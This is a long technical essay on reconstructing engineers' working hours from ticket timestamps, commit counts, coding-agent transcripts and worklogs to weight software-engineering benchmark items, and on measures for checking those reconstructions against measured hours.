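In a follow-up, *Identifying Productivity Drivers by Modeling Work Units Using Partial Data*, Graves and Mockus prove a more general version. Once the procedure has converged, overlapping tickets have hours proportional to their predictions, even if they overlap only through a chain of other tickets. This does not hold when one ticket takes up a whole month.

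The follow-up also includes a simulation that gives an idea of how large the remaining errors could be. In it, each ticket's effort varies randomly around the regression's prediction, following an exponential distribution. The researchers assumed this distribution and say they chose it partly because other studies suggest that the spread of real effort grows in proportion to its average. Under this assumption, even if the regression predicted average effort perfectly, one ticket in ten would take more than 2.3 times the predicted effort, and one in ten would take less than about a ninth of it.

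As with Buchner and Riehle's tax estimates, such errors average out for the original purpose of learning whether fixes took more effort than new features or whether a tool saved time. They may not average out in a test set of only a hundred tickets, where a few tickets could account for most of the hours.

### Working without timesheets

Many teams have no timesheets, and the details in existing timesheets may be unreliable. Siy and Mockus, in *Measuring Domain Engineering Effects on Software Change Cost*, explain that when a project exceeds its budget, managers tend to charge its work to projects that are still within theirs. Instead of using financial records, they assumed that each developer put in one month of effort in every month with ticket activity and none in the other months.

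Graves and Mockus had already run a similar test, replacing the monthly totals with yearly ones spread evenly over 12 months, and got nearly the same regression. The size exponent moved from 0.26 to 0.25, and the yearly increase in effort stayed the same to three decimal places. The only large change, about 22%, was in the factor for a developer who had twice stopped making changes for half a year or more. Siy and Mockus's rule about empty months would have prevented most of that change.

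The simulation in the follow-up is less reassuring. It generated 100 artificial datasets from a known regression, with tickets that overlapped about as often as real ones: about 30% were still open when the same developer opened the next. Graves and Mockus then ran the procedure twice, once with every month set to the same total and once with the exact totals. The average results, converted to multipliers, were:

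| Effect on effort | True | Every month equal | Exact totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the size | 1.48 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Fault fix instead of new code | 1.36 | 1.19 | 1.40 |
| Working without a helpful tool | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Cleanup instead of new code | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

Treating all monthly totals as equal roughly halves most of the estimated effects. The tickets' estimated times then differ less than they should, which moves the time-weighted score towards the unweighted share of tickets solved. Real monthly totals vary less than the simulated ones, so the effects probably shrink less in practice.

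With exact totals, the estimates of the first three effects are close to the truth. The estimate for cleanup work is too low, apparently because such work was rare and the developers who did it differed from the rest. The run with exact totals also started from the true effort in every cell instead of an even split. That may have helped, although in the other run, starting from a split based on how long each ticket was open instead of an even split made no difference.

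The researchers knew the true effort of every simulated ticket, but they compared only the regression's coefficients. A direct test on real tickets is now possible. Shape of Code's *Detailed management data on 1,211 software projects* (2026) describes a newly released collection with about ten times as much data as the largest comparable set. A researcher could add up each developer's recorded hours by month, hide the hours for individual tasks, run the procedure and compare its estimates with the hidden hours.

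Borrowing published coefficients would save fitting a new regression, but they vary a lot even within one product. All four of these samples come from the 5ESS:

| Sample | Developers | Effort at ten times the size | Fault fixes relative to new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code decay | 11 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Use of an editing tool | 9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Comparison of subsystems | 18 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Screen forms (Siy and Mockus) | 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

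In its discussion of the editing tool, the paper gives 1.26 as the factor for fixes, which doesn't match its own coefficient. Either way, fixes took about twice as much effort as new code in one sample and slightly less in another. A machine-learning team in 2026 has no reason to expect its figures to match any of these, so anyone building an estimator for the team would have to refit the regression on its full history.

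### Monthly totals from commit counts

For engineers at one company, contracted hours minus leave give a reasonable monthly total. That doesn't work for open-source projects, where a contributor might be a full-time employee or an occasional volunteer. *Estimating Development Effort in Free/Open Source Software Projects by Mining Software Repositories* (Robles, González-Barahona and colleagues, 2014) proposes estimating each contributor's total from their number of commits.

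Their method counts a contributor's commits over six months and compares the count with a threshold. Anyone at or above the threshold counts as full-time and gets six person-months, where a person-month is a month of 40-hour weeks. Anyone below it gets

person-months = 6 × commits / threshold

To find the threshold, they ask contributors whether they work on the project full-time, then look for the commit count that best separates the yes answers from the no answers. They first tried this on OpenStack, a cloud-software project with over 200 participating companies. They e-mailed 1,407 contributors, received 131 answers and settled on a threshold of 12 commits. The estimated total was 8,655 person-months over the life of the project, half of what it would be if everyone with at least one commit counted as full-time.

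They chose 12 because it came closest to balancing the two kinds of mistake. A part-timer who counts as full-time raises the total and a full-timer who counts as part-time lowers it, so the two errors partly cancel. Their measure of this balance, which they call goodness, is

goodness = 1 − |false positives − false negatives| / (true positives + false positives + false negatives)

where a positive is someone whom the threshold labels as full-time. At 12 commits, goodness is 0.979 and the two kinds of mistake differ by just one person.

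The number of people in the wrong category is much higher. Robles, Capiluppi and colleagues (2022), in *Development Effort Estimation in Free/Open Source Software*, report that 37 of the OpenStack respondents called themselves full-time and 54 did not. These counts and the goodness score imply that the threshold misclassified about 10 of the part-timers and 11 of the full-timers, or nearly a quarter of the 91. Goodness would be a perfect 1 even if every full-timer fell below the threshold, as long as an equal number of part-timers were above it.

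The later study applies the method to five more projects, with 1,028 survey responses in total.

| Project | Threshold (commits in six months) |
|---|---|
| OpenStack | 12 |
| Moodle | 14 |
| Linux | 17 |
| WebKit | 16–19 |
| Ceph | 24 |
| MediaWiki | 36–37 |

In each project, the mistakes cancel out to within one person. Robles and colleagues attribute the differences between the projects' thresholds mainly to review and squashing. OpenStack, which has the lowest threshold, normally requires approval from two maintainers and squashes each change into one commit. For projects that don't squash, the researchers suggest counting days with at least one commit. They also hope that other projects can use the threshold of a project with similar practices, but six projects are too few to show how well that would work.

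These totals were meant for whole projects. In an example from Robles and colleagues, a full-time OpenStack developer with six commits in six months is credited with three person-months instead of six. In a project with hundreds of contributors, an overestimate for someone else may offset this. But in a test set, all of that developer's tickets get half the hours they should. If the set also includes an equal amount of work by a correctly classified colleague, a system that solves only the colleague's tickets scores 67% instead of 50%.

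The formula also assigns very different amounts of time to commits on either side of the threshold. At 160 hours to the month, each commit by an OpenStack contributor with fewer than 12 adds 80 hours. The most active respondent made 201 commits and is still credited with six person-months, or less than 5 hours per commit. Some of that gap may be real, but 80 hours is certainly too much for a typo that a volunteer fixed in an afternoon.

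The total effort estimated for the second half of 2013 equals about 440 people working full-time. OpenStack members thought this sounded reasonable because the project's foundation believed over 250 developers were working on it professionally. But that leaves up to 190 full-time equivalents unexplained, so the check is loose.

The survey may be more useful to a test builder than the formula. Respondents also reported how many hours a week they spent on the project, with options from under 5 to over 40. Anyone who can contact the engineers behind the test items can ask the same question and use the answers directly as totals. Six-month averages are coarse, but the test with yearly totals suggests that this makes the regression only slightly worse.

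### Hours that belong to no merged ticket

Even an accurate monthly total includes meetings, support, code review, and unmerged work. Graves and Mockus cite a figure of 47% for the share of developers' effort that went into coding changes. The figure comes from *People, Organizations, and Process Improvement* (1994) by Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta, who had studied the same project four years earlier.

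The table has no row for the other 53%, so the procedure spreads it over the tickets. Graves and Mockus suggest multiplying the final results by 0.47 if the absolute effort matters. Ticket A in the example above would fall from 267 hours to about 126. This uniform correction doesn't affect the time-weighted score, but it does change a time horizon, the length of task at which an AI system succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Without it, every task would look more than twice as long as it was, and the horizon would roughly double too.

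A single percentage is a crude correction because the share of time spent coding varies between people and companies. Meyer and colleagues, who defined coding differently, put it at 21%. Variation between engineers can change the score. Suppose one engineer spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on ticket A and the rest on meetings and support, while another spends 36 hours on ticket B and 4 in meetings. A system that solves only A scores 20/56, or 36%. Counting each engineer's whole week as ticket time raises the score to 40/80, or 50%.

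The lower figure is better for a claim about the authors' work. Solving ticket A doesn't answer the first engineer's support requests, so there is no reason to credit the system with them. But a meeting about A's design was part of the work on A, and a builder with access to calendars could add it.

Spreading the overhead is easier to defend when estimating what a ticket cost the company. Even then, the result shouldn't be presented as the share of engineers' time that an AI system could replace. If merged tickets take 47% of the hours and the system scores 60% on them, it has solved tickets that account for about 28% of the engineers' time.

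Abandoned work needs more care, especially in machine learning, where many ideas fail. If an engineer tries three fixes for one fault and discards the first two, those hours belong to the ticket, because finding the right fix was the job. But suppose an engineer tests five ideas for making a model more accurate, spends 8 hours on each under a separate ticket, and merges only the one that works. The merged ticket gets all 40 hours if the table includes only merged tickets, but about 8 if the abandoned tickets have their own rows.

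If the task description names the successful idea, the AI system skips the search and should get credit for only 8 hours. Credit for the full 40 hours would make sense if the system had to improve the model without being told how.

Leaving out any other ticket has the same effect. Test builders usually keep only a fraction of a team's tickets, such as those with reliable tests. If an engineer closed six tickets in a month and only one qualifies for the test set, running the procedure on just the qualifying tickets would assign that one the entire month. The builder should therefore divide the hours among all of the engineer's tickets, merged or not, and select the test items afterwards.

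Support and meetings can also have a row, open every month. The regression can't predict the time they take from deltas or change types, so the builder has to estimate it from calendars, support logs or a short survey and subtract it from each month's total before dividing the rest. A rough figure for each engineer is probably better than 47% for everyone, because a team lead and a new hire are unlikely to spend the same share of their week on tickets.

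## Tickets on which coding agents did part of the work

All the methods so far depend on a person having made the commits. On many recent tickets, they were made by a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs tests and commits the result while an engineer gives instructions and checks the outcome. On these tickets, unlike older ones, the hours the engineer worked differ from the hours the work would have taken without AI, and the commit times don't measure either.

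Suppose a ticket would take an engineer six hours by hand. The engineer spends 10:00 to 10:08 writing instructions for an agent, then turns to another ticket. The agent commits at 10:30, 10:50, 11:10 and 11:30, then stops. The engineer reads the result until 12:05 and sends a one-line correction. The agent makes its last commit at 12:20, and the engineer checks it for ten minutes before merging.

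The engineer's active time is 53 minutes. With its default settings, git-hours gives 3.8 hours, including a two-hour allowance for work before the first commit. DX's settings give 2.1 hours.

Agents also seem to commit more often than people. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) analyzed 24,014 merged pull requests by agents, with 440,295 commits, and 5,081 by humans, with 23,242 commits. Agents averaged 18 commits per pull request and humans fewer than five, though a few very long pull requests may account for some of the difference. An allowance that suits a team's older tickets is therefore probably wrong for its newer ones.

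Leaving out the agent's commits would help, but they are hard to find. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains that many agents commit from the developer's command line. Some add a line naming the agent as co-author, and others leave no trace. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that commits by OpenAI's agent Codex appear under the developer's own GitHub login and that fewer than 2% carry any marker.

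One engineer may also run several agents at once. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft, who estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time running parallel AI sessions, 49% with a single session and 6% without AI. Three sessions at once was typical. The study recruited people who already worked this way, so the shares don't apply to developers in general. Participants mostly started extra sessions to fill time they would have spent waiting. One participant, who had five or six sessions running, was almost always answering an agent's questions or redirecting it. The gap between two commits on one ticket may therefore include work on several other tickets.

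### How much of the work agents do

The largest figures for AI-written code come from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The attribution is incomplete, and automatic generators produced some of the other lines, so people probably wrote less than the remaining 20%.

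An agent's share of the lines written can differ from its share of tickets or hours. If Claude wrote one 4,000-line test suite and engineers wrote nine 50-line fixes by hand, Claude would have written about 90% of the lines but completed only 10% of the tickets. Anthropic warns that line counts overstate productivity, and reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Some human hours have moved from writing code to reading it.

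OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent runtime, so this is an average of about 25 hours of runtime per person per day. Before June, total agent runtime was still below human labour.

Runtime can't be converted into the hours a person would have needed, because an agent might finish a day's work in ten minutes or spend eight hours on a fix that fails. The average also hides large differences between people. The median researcher used a little over $600 of computation a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Like Anthropic's percentage, the figure is self-reported and comes from internal records the public can't inspect.

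Agents do less of the work at most other companies. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of more than 700 software companies. By March 2026, 95% of them had introduced coding agents, but agents were responsible for only 10.8% of pull requests. The average time from submission to merge still rose by 49% after the companies introduced agents, so the company that He and colleagues studied isn't the only place where intervals got longer.

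### Timing people from transcripts

Coding agents can keep a transcript, a log of every instruction and every action with its time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried in February 2026 to measure working time from these logs. METR's researcher took 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and calculated for each person and day

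time-savings factor = estimated hours without AI / hours with AI

To estimate the hours worked with AI, the study divides the day into 10-minute windows and counts each window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counts once even if the person messaged several agents in it, so parallel sessions don't inflate the day's total.

The engineer in the example sent messages at 10:08 and 12:05, so the rule counts two windows, or 20 minutes, instead of 53. It misses most of the 35 minutes spent reading the result and all of the final check, because the engineer typed nothing during that time. The undercount is probably largest on difficult tickets, where an engineer has the most reason to read an agent's code closely.

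The rule can also overcount, because a five-second "yes, go on" counts as a whole window. One staff member averaged 11.3 hours of Claude Code use per day under this rule, or 68 windows, which could come from just 68 short messages. The same person often had more than ten terminal sessions open and sometimes left agents running alone for one to three hours or more.

To get hours for single sessions, which is closer to what a test builder needs, METR divided each window equally among the sessions the person wrote to. This is the equal split again, applied to ten-minute windows instead of weeks. It can assign very little time to a session. In the most extreme case, a staff member sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The estimate without AI was 785 minutes and the factor was 196, so the rule assigned the session about four minutes. Reading the evaluation could easily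 take longer.

*SWE-chat* (2026), which analyzes sessions from real users, treats silent periods differently. It takes the full running time and subtracts idle periods of over two minutes in which neither the user nor the agent acts. In the example, this gives 97 minutes if the agent never pauses while working. The engineer was doing something else for all 97 of those minutes, and the 35 minutes of reading are removed as idle time. The measure was meant for session efficiency and is unsuitable for a test builder estimating human hours.

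Screen recordings avoid the problem. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) assigns every moment of a session to one of 14 states, including viewing code, viewing the agent's response, writing a prompt and being idle. Two researchers who coded the same fifth of the video agreed well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). But someone has to watch the recordings, which is only practical for a small sample. It takes less effort to combine the transcript with a record of which window was in the foreground, as Meta does for its code changes, and scrolling through the agent's code would still count as work.

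### Estimating the hours without AI

METR used two language models to estimate the other half of the factor. GPT-4o shortened the transcript by summarizing the agent's actions, but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then classified which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer with full context would need to produce the successful output. Under the instructions, failed requests, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents count as zero.

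These rules don't quite match any of the quantities a test builder might want. The time a ticket takes an engineer with full context doesn't measure how hard it would be for a newcomer. Leaving out abandoned work is also risky for debugging, because the failed attempts may have been needed to find the fix.

METR checked the model's estimates against 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated eight more from the resulting pull requests and tickets alone. The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with some larger misses, and most were too high.

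A constant excess would affect only a time horizon, but errors that vary from ticket to ticket also distort the time-weighted score. The human figures are guesses too, since nobody had done these tasks without AI, so the correlation of 0.83 measures agreement between two kinds of estimate. Anthropic's comparison of model estimates with tracked ticket hours, which METR cites, found a much weaker correlation.

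The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 once METR allowed for variation between days. The person with the highest had an average of 2.3 main agents running at once, and the person with the lowest 1.05. METR's researcher calls the factor a soft upper bound on the true gain in productivity, for several reasons:

- People use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise do. Of the eight sessions that one person judged from pull requests and tickets, 3.5 were work of this kind, and they made up about 47% of the estimated time.
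- The model tends to assume success when a user leaves without complaining, and it reads each transcript separately, so it can credit work that the user undid or repeated in a later session.
- Staff specialize, so they would have been faster than a generic experienced engineer.
- The transcripts leave out meetings and other work without the agent. Someone with a factor of 4 for half the day and 1 for the rest gains only 2.5 overall.

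The first reason creates a problem for a test set. If nobody would have built a tool by hand, an estimate that it would have taken six hours is hypothetical. The estimate can still describe how hard the tool is to build, but a score that counts those hours can't be presented as a share of the labour that engineers used to perform.

Asking the engineers may be no better. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR warns that such answers may be far off, because developers in its early-2025 experiment overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average.

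### METR's productivity experiment

Developers in that experiment did some tasks without AI, so unaided time did not have to be guessed. They listed tasks from their own open-source projects, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each, and the developers recorded how long the work took. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second round in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. In February 2026, it announced that the results were unreliable and that it would change the design (METR, 2026).

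In a METR study, some developers found it hard to report the hours for a task because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. METR considers the measurements unreliable for people who used several agents at once. These developers were paid to record their time as they worked, and recovering the same hours from timestamps a year later is even harder.

METR considered the selection of people and tasks a bigger problem. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. The estimated change in task time with AI was −18% for returning developers and −4% for new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

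The options METR listed for future work include shorter and more intensive experiments, randomizing whole developers instead of tasks, and giving everyone the same task. METR tried the last of these in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, working with one of two Claude models. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because the budget was set in active hours, nobody had to reconstruct them afterwards. The result also means that the human time recorded on a ticket depends on which model the engineer was using at the time.

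### Three options for a test builder

The simplest option is to use only tickets from before agents were common. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) dates the earliest pull request by any of the agents studied to 24 December 2024, so the end of 2024 is a reasonable cutoff. A stricter cutoff would be June 2021, when the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot first became available, but that would exclude another three and a half years of tickets.

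The drawback is that a model may have seen the answers. Fixes from 2023 in a public repository have been online for years, and a model released in 2026 has probably trained on some of them. It may then solve a ticket from memory, which raises S even if the model couldn't do the work otherwise. Private repositories reduce this risk. Old tickets may also describe tools and training methods that machine-learning teams no longer use.

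Keeping recent tickets and screening out those with agent commits works poorly. Horikawa and colleagues removed the agents' signatures from commits in 1,226 repositories and tested whether software could still identify them. Out of every 1,000 commits, 59 came from agents. The best detector would flag about 88 commits, of which only 29 came from agents, and miss the other 30 agent commits. It relied mainly on long messages and large changes, so a builder who discards everything it flags will probably lose many large tickets whose code people wrote by hand, and these often carry the most weight. Asking the team which tickets involved agents is better.

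Recording human attention from transcripts is the right choice if the claim concerns the hours engineers spend now. It requires transcripts from every tool they used, and it changes the meaning of the score. Suppose two tickets would each take ten hours by hand, but with an agent one takes half an hour of attention and the other takes six hours. A system that solves only the first scores 50% if tickets are weighted by unaided hours and 8% if they are weighted by attention. The 8% fairly measures how much of the remaining human work the system could take over, but it is a poor measure of what the system can do, because work that earlier agents already handled well gets almost no weight.

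These weights also go out of date quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had said a few months earlier. METR, which collected these answers for a review of the company, considers them very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But even a much smaller change would mean that an hour of attention in autumn represents a different amount of work than an hour in spring.

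Estimating unaided time keeps recent tickets on the same scale as old ones, and it is the only option of the three that gives a time horizon for new work. However, each estimate is off by perhaps a factor of two to three, and there is no true value to check it against. A builder could have engineers do a few recent tickets without AI, but METR's experience suggests that many would refuse, and that the tickets they accepted would be the ones where AI helps least.

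For a score meant to measure what a system can do, the best compromise is probably to rely on private tickets from before 2025 and report recent tickets, with estimated hours, as a separate score. If the two scores differ widely, the cause could be memorized answers, bad estimates or a real change in the work. Attention hours shouldn't go into either sum, because they would make a six-hour ticket from 2023 count almost seven times as much as the ticket in the example, which would also have taken six hours by hand.

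## Checking reconstructed hours against measured hours

Timestamps on tickets from before 2025 mostly reflect work done without agents, but a builder still has to reconstruct the hours from them, and there is little evidence of how accurate the reconstructions are. A direct test would run the method on the timestamps of tickets whose hours were measured, then compare the reconstructed hours with the measured ones. Most people who proposed these methods checked them against data that was easier to get.

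| Method | What its proponents compared it with | Measured hours per item? |
|---|---|---|
| Time in status, open-to-merge interval | Other timestamps | No |
| git-hours with adjusted settings | The shape of the resulting distributions | No |
| Buchner and Riehle's rules | Six interviews | No |
| Stenzel's improved version | A generous upper limit on hours | No |
| Bishop's working rate | The gap since the previous commit | No |
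| Graves and Mockus's table of tickets and months | Developers' ratings of easy, medium or hard; simulated tickets | No |
| Robles and colleagues' commit threshold | Survey answers about full-time work | No |
| Google's InSession | One-day diaries, by activity | No |
| Meta's DAT | Screen recordings of about 20 diffs | Yes |

The one method with a direct test, DAT, can't be applied to old tickets elsewhere.

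### What could serve as the true hours

Some teams can check reconstructed hours against worklogs they already have for old tickets, but engineers often fill these in from memory. *Combining Self-reported and Automatic Data to Improve Programming Effort Measurement* (Hochstein, Basili and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier check by Perry and colleagues, in which developers wrote a diary at the end of each day and observers watched them for five days over 12 weeks. On average the developers overstated their time by only 2.8% a day, but agreement with the observer ranged from 0.58 for one person to 0.95 for another. Each person tended to err consistently in one direction, and many forgot to write down interruptions.

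If one engineer always logs too much time and another too little, a team's total can be nearly right while the relative sizes of its tickets are wrong. Engineers also log time in different levels of detail. In a study by Hochstein and colleagues, one industrial programmer logged work in minutes and another in days.

Engineers have less time to forget how long a task took if they are asked as soon as they finish. METR took this approach in an early-2025 experiment with 16 open-source developers and 246 tasks averaging two hours, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). For each task, developers recorded their active time before and after the first review, excluding time spent waiting for review.

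The developers also recorded their screens. On the recorded tasks, allowing AI lengthened the work by 24% based on self-reports and by 25% based on the total length of the recordings. The close match is reassuring for the experiment, but it is little evidence that the self-reported times for single tasks are accurate. The two percentages would still match if every developer had overstated every task by half, and random errors could also average out.

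In another part of the study, METR's staff labelled 128 recordings by hand, then dropped those where the developer had broken the no-AI rule, where the recording was faulty for over a tenth of its length, or where the self-report differed from the recording by more than 20%. That left 74, so at most 54 of the 128 self-reports (42%) were off by more than 20%. The number is presumably lower, since some recordings were dropped for the other two reasons.

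Screen recordings also have errors, because they miss work on paper and keep running when the engineer does something else (one developer said he went on Twitter while the AI generated code). Labelling the recordings fixes the second error by marking idle time to within about ten seconds. But someone has to watch all the footage to label it, and METR labelled only 143 hours, or 29% of the hours worked.

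The remaining option is to have somebody do the task again under a timer. An original author who remembers the fix will be too fast, and timing a new engineer measures how long the task takes that engineer, not how long it took the original author. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) includes a ticket that the repository's maintainers completed much faster than outsiders because they knew the codebase.

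In the same paper, researchers watched 50 recordings of people doing timed tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit, so the recorded time was 1.3 to 4 times the actual working time. The same few minutes hardly matter on a ten-hour task, so timed repeats make short items look too long compared with long ones.

### The Maryland comparison

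Hochstein and colleagues compared students' own logs with an automatic record. The students took parallel-programming courses at four American universities, and each assignment needed around ten hours. A modified compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, recorded the time of every compile. It also asked how long the student had been working since the last one. The researchers then estimated hours with a rule much like git-hours, with compiles in place of commits:

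- If the student answered the question, count the answer.
- If there was no answer and the gap was 45 minutes or less, count the gap.
- If there was no answer and the gap was longer, count the student's average answer, or 5 minutes for someone who never answered.

These settings came from data, unlike the git-hours defaults. After the researchers removed students whose answers made no sense, three quarters of the gaps that the remaining students marked as breaks lasted over 43 minutes. In one class, the median stretch of work before the first compile was 4 minutes.

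Across 56 comparisons, the automatic figure was on average 3.7 hours lower than the log, or 26% of average effort, which implies averages of roughly 12 hours for the automatic figure and 16 for the log. The standard deviation of the difference was 11.7 hours, almost as long as a typical assignment took. One student logged 44 hours for one assignment and 63 for another, in entries of up to 14 hours. Three others logged only one hour each when the compiler showed more than ten.

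The researchers had two unreliable figures and couldn't tell which was wrong, so they had an observer sit beside two programmers and keep a separate log. The table shows each method's error against the observer's total.

| Method | First programmer, 2.17 hours | Second programmer, 9.05 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer's own log | +13% | −1% |
| Compiles plus answers | −3% | −8% |
| Time spent editing files | −12% | −5% |
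| All recorded events, 45-minute limit | – | +0.3% |
| Compiles only, 45-minute limit, no allowance | – | about −30% |

The first programmer logged hours, which people tend to round to the nearest quarter hour. The second logged start and stop times, which may explain why the second log was so much closer.

The last two rows matter most for a builder. A simple gap rule was almost exact when the record included edits, commands, compiles and test runs, but it missed nearly a third of the hours when the record had only compiles. Engineers usually commit far less often than they compile, so a commit-based estimate depends even more on its allowance. An allowance can be badly wrong for a given session. In one session in the study, the rule added the programmer's average of 18 minutes for work before the first compile, but the observer had counted 3 minutes.

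The programmer's longest stretch of work without a recorded event was 20 minutes spent reading code and output. InSession's 10-minute limit and the two-minute limit that Meyer and colleagues used would both have dropped it.

Two programmers are too few to establish an error rate, and one of them belonged to the research group. Both also worked on exercises with no code review. But the study does suggest a better reference than either source alone:

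total hours = automatic hours + (1 − k) × reported hours

where k is the share of the reported hours that the engineer spent on a machine with monitoring. Suppose an editor log shows 5.5 hours for the invented ticket, and the engineer reports 7 hours, 80% of them on that machine. The total is 5.5 + 0.2 × 7, or 6.9 hours, against a true figure of 6.5. Hochstein and colleagues also suggest discarding a log that overlaps too little with the automatic record.

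### Timesheets that learn from timesheets

IBM's Timesheet Assistant estimates the hours for each task so that developers can fill in their timesheets more accurately. The company tried it on one software maintenance project and regarded the result as preliminary validation. *Intelligent Timesheet Assistance*, a patent application from July 2010, describes a similar design but gives no accuracy figures.

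The design fits a linear regression that predicts the hours developers reported for past tasks from the type of task, the size and complexity of the change, the kinds of files and the developer's expertise. Expertise in a file is the share of its code that the developer has updated. The regression doesn't use commit times.

The tool shows its estimate to the developer, who can accept or correct it, and a manager approves the timesheet. The tool later refits the regression on approved timesheets. If a developer accepts a suggested 6 hours for a job that took 9, the tool's own error becomes part of its training data. Estimates and reported hours could then agree more closely without either becoming more accurate. A builder who wants to use worklogs as true hours should therefore ask whether software suggested any of the entries.

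### Three measures of agreement

Given measured hours for a sample of tickets, there are three useful ways to describe how well a method did.

The typical reconstruction ratio measures bias. It is the exponential of the average log error, so a value of 2 means the method typically gives twice the true hours. The standard deviation of the log error measures scatter around that ratio. A value of 0.69 corresponds to a factor of 2 in either direction, because e^0.69 is about 2. The log correlation measures how closely the logarithms of the reconstructed and true hours follow a straight line.

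Here are three invented methods applied to tickets that took 1, 4 and 16 hours. The last column gives the time-weighted score of a system that solves only the two shorter tickets.

| Method | Hours | Typical ratio | SD of log error | Log correlation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hours | 1, 4, 16 | – | – | – | 24% |
| Doubling | 2, 8, 32 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 24% |
| Compressed | 2, 4, 8 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 43% |
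| Scattered | 2, 2, 16 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 20% |

The typical ratio can be 1 even when individual errors are large, because the errors can cancel, as they do for the last two methods. A constant bias doesn't change the standard deviation. The standard deviation also doesn't distinguish random errors from compression, where short tickets come out too long and long ones too short. Neither bias nor compression lowers the correlation, so the compressed method has a perfect correlation even though it has the worst score.

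Correlation also depends on how much the tickets' true hours vary. Suppose a method's log errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 and are unrelated to the true hours. The correlation is 0.91 if the log true hours have a standard deviation of 1.5, but it falls to 0.58 if their standard deviation is 0.5, although the method is no less accurate.

To convert a log correlation r into an error in hours, use

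residual = spread × √(1 − r²)

After the best straight-line correction, the remaining log error has a standard deviation of s√(1 − r²), where s is the standard deviation of the log of measured hours and r is the correlation between the logs of reconstructed and measured hours. With r = 0.67, the square root is 0.74. If s is 1.5, the remaining standard deviation is 1.11, so the typical error is still a factor of e^1.11, or about 3. The value of 1.5 is an assumption, but not an extreme one. If the typical ticket takes 4 hours, it puts about two thirds of tickets between 54 minutes and 18 hours.

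Estimating the same hours for every ticket would leave a typical error of a factor of e^1.5, or 4.5. A correlation of 0.67 only reduces that to a factor of 3. Reducing it to a factor of 2 requires a correlation of about 0.89.

### The rival that only reads the ticket

A test builder can also estimate hours without timestamps, by having a person or a language model read the ticket and guess. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) checked a model's guesses against tracked time in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, a report from Anthropic. They used 1,000 Jira tickets from open-source projects, each with a developer's initial estimate and the time tracked afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only the title and description of each ticket and had to answer with a number of hours. In a second version, it also received ten other tickets with their true times.

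The last column below uses the formula above and assumes a spread of 1.5, though these tickets may have a different spread.

| Estimate | Rank correlation | Log correlation | Typical error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 | Factor of 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 | Factor of 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 | Factor of 3.7 |

Tamkin and McCrory call the model's estimates only slightly worse than the developers'. That is fair for the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the tickets, but on the log scale the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variance in tracked time and the model's for about 21%.

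The developers' figure may overstate their accuracy, though. Someone who estimated four hours and took five might well log four, so the estimate would match the "true" hours despite being wrong. The developers also knew the code and had seen how long similar tickets took.

Claude's estimates were too high overall. They were also compressed, with short tasks overestimated and long tasks underestimated. One would expect this from cautious guesses made with little information, but it makes the tickets look more alike than they were. The estimates were also far more consistent than accurate. On a separate set of conversations, Claude's answers to reworded versions of the question had log correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 with each other. The correlation of 0.83 that METR found between a model's estimates and those of METR staff also measures agreement between guesses.

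These figures are for estimates Claude made from ticket descriptions, not from timestamps. Claude had no record of the work itself, not even the final code change. Timestamps contain traces of the work, so a method that uses them should do better. If it can't beat 0.46 on the same tickets, the builder might as well have a model read the descriptions. Sonnet 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4, so the score to beat may be higher with a newer model.

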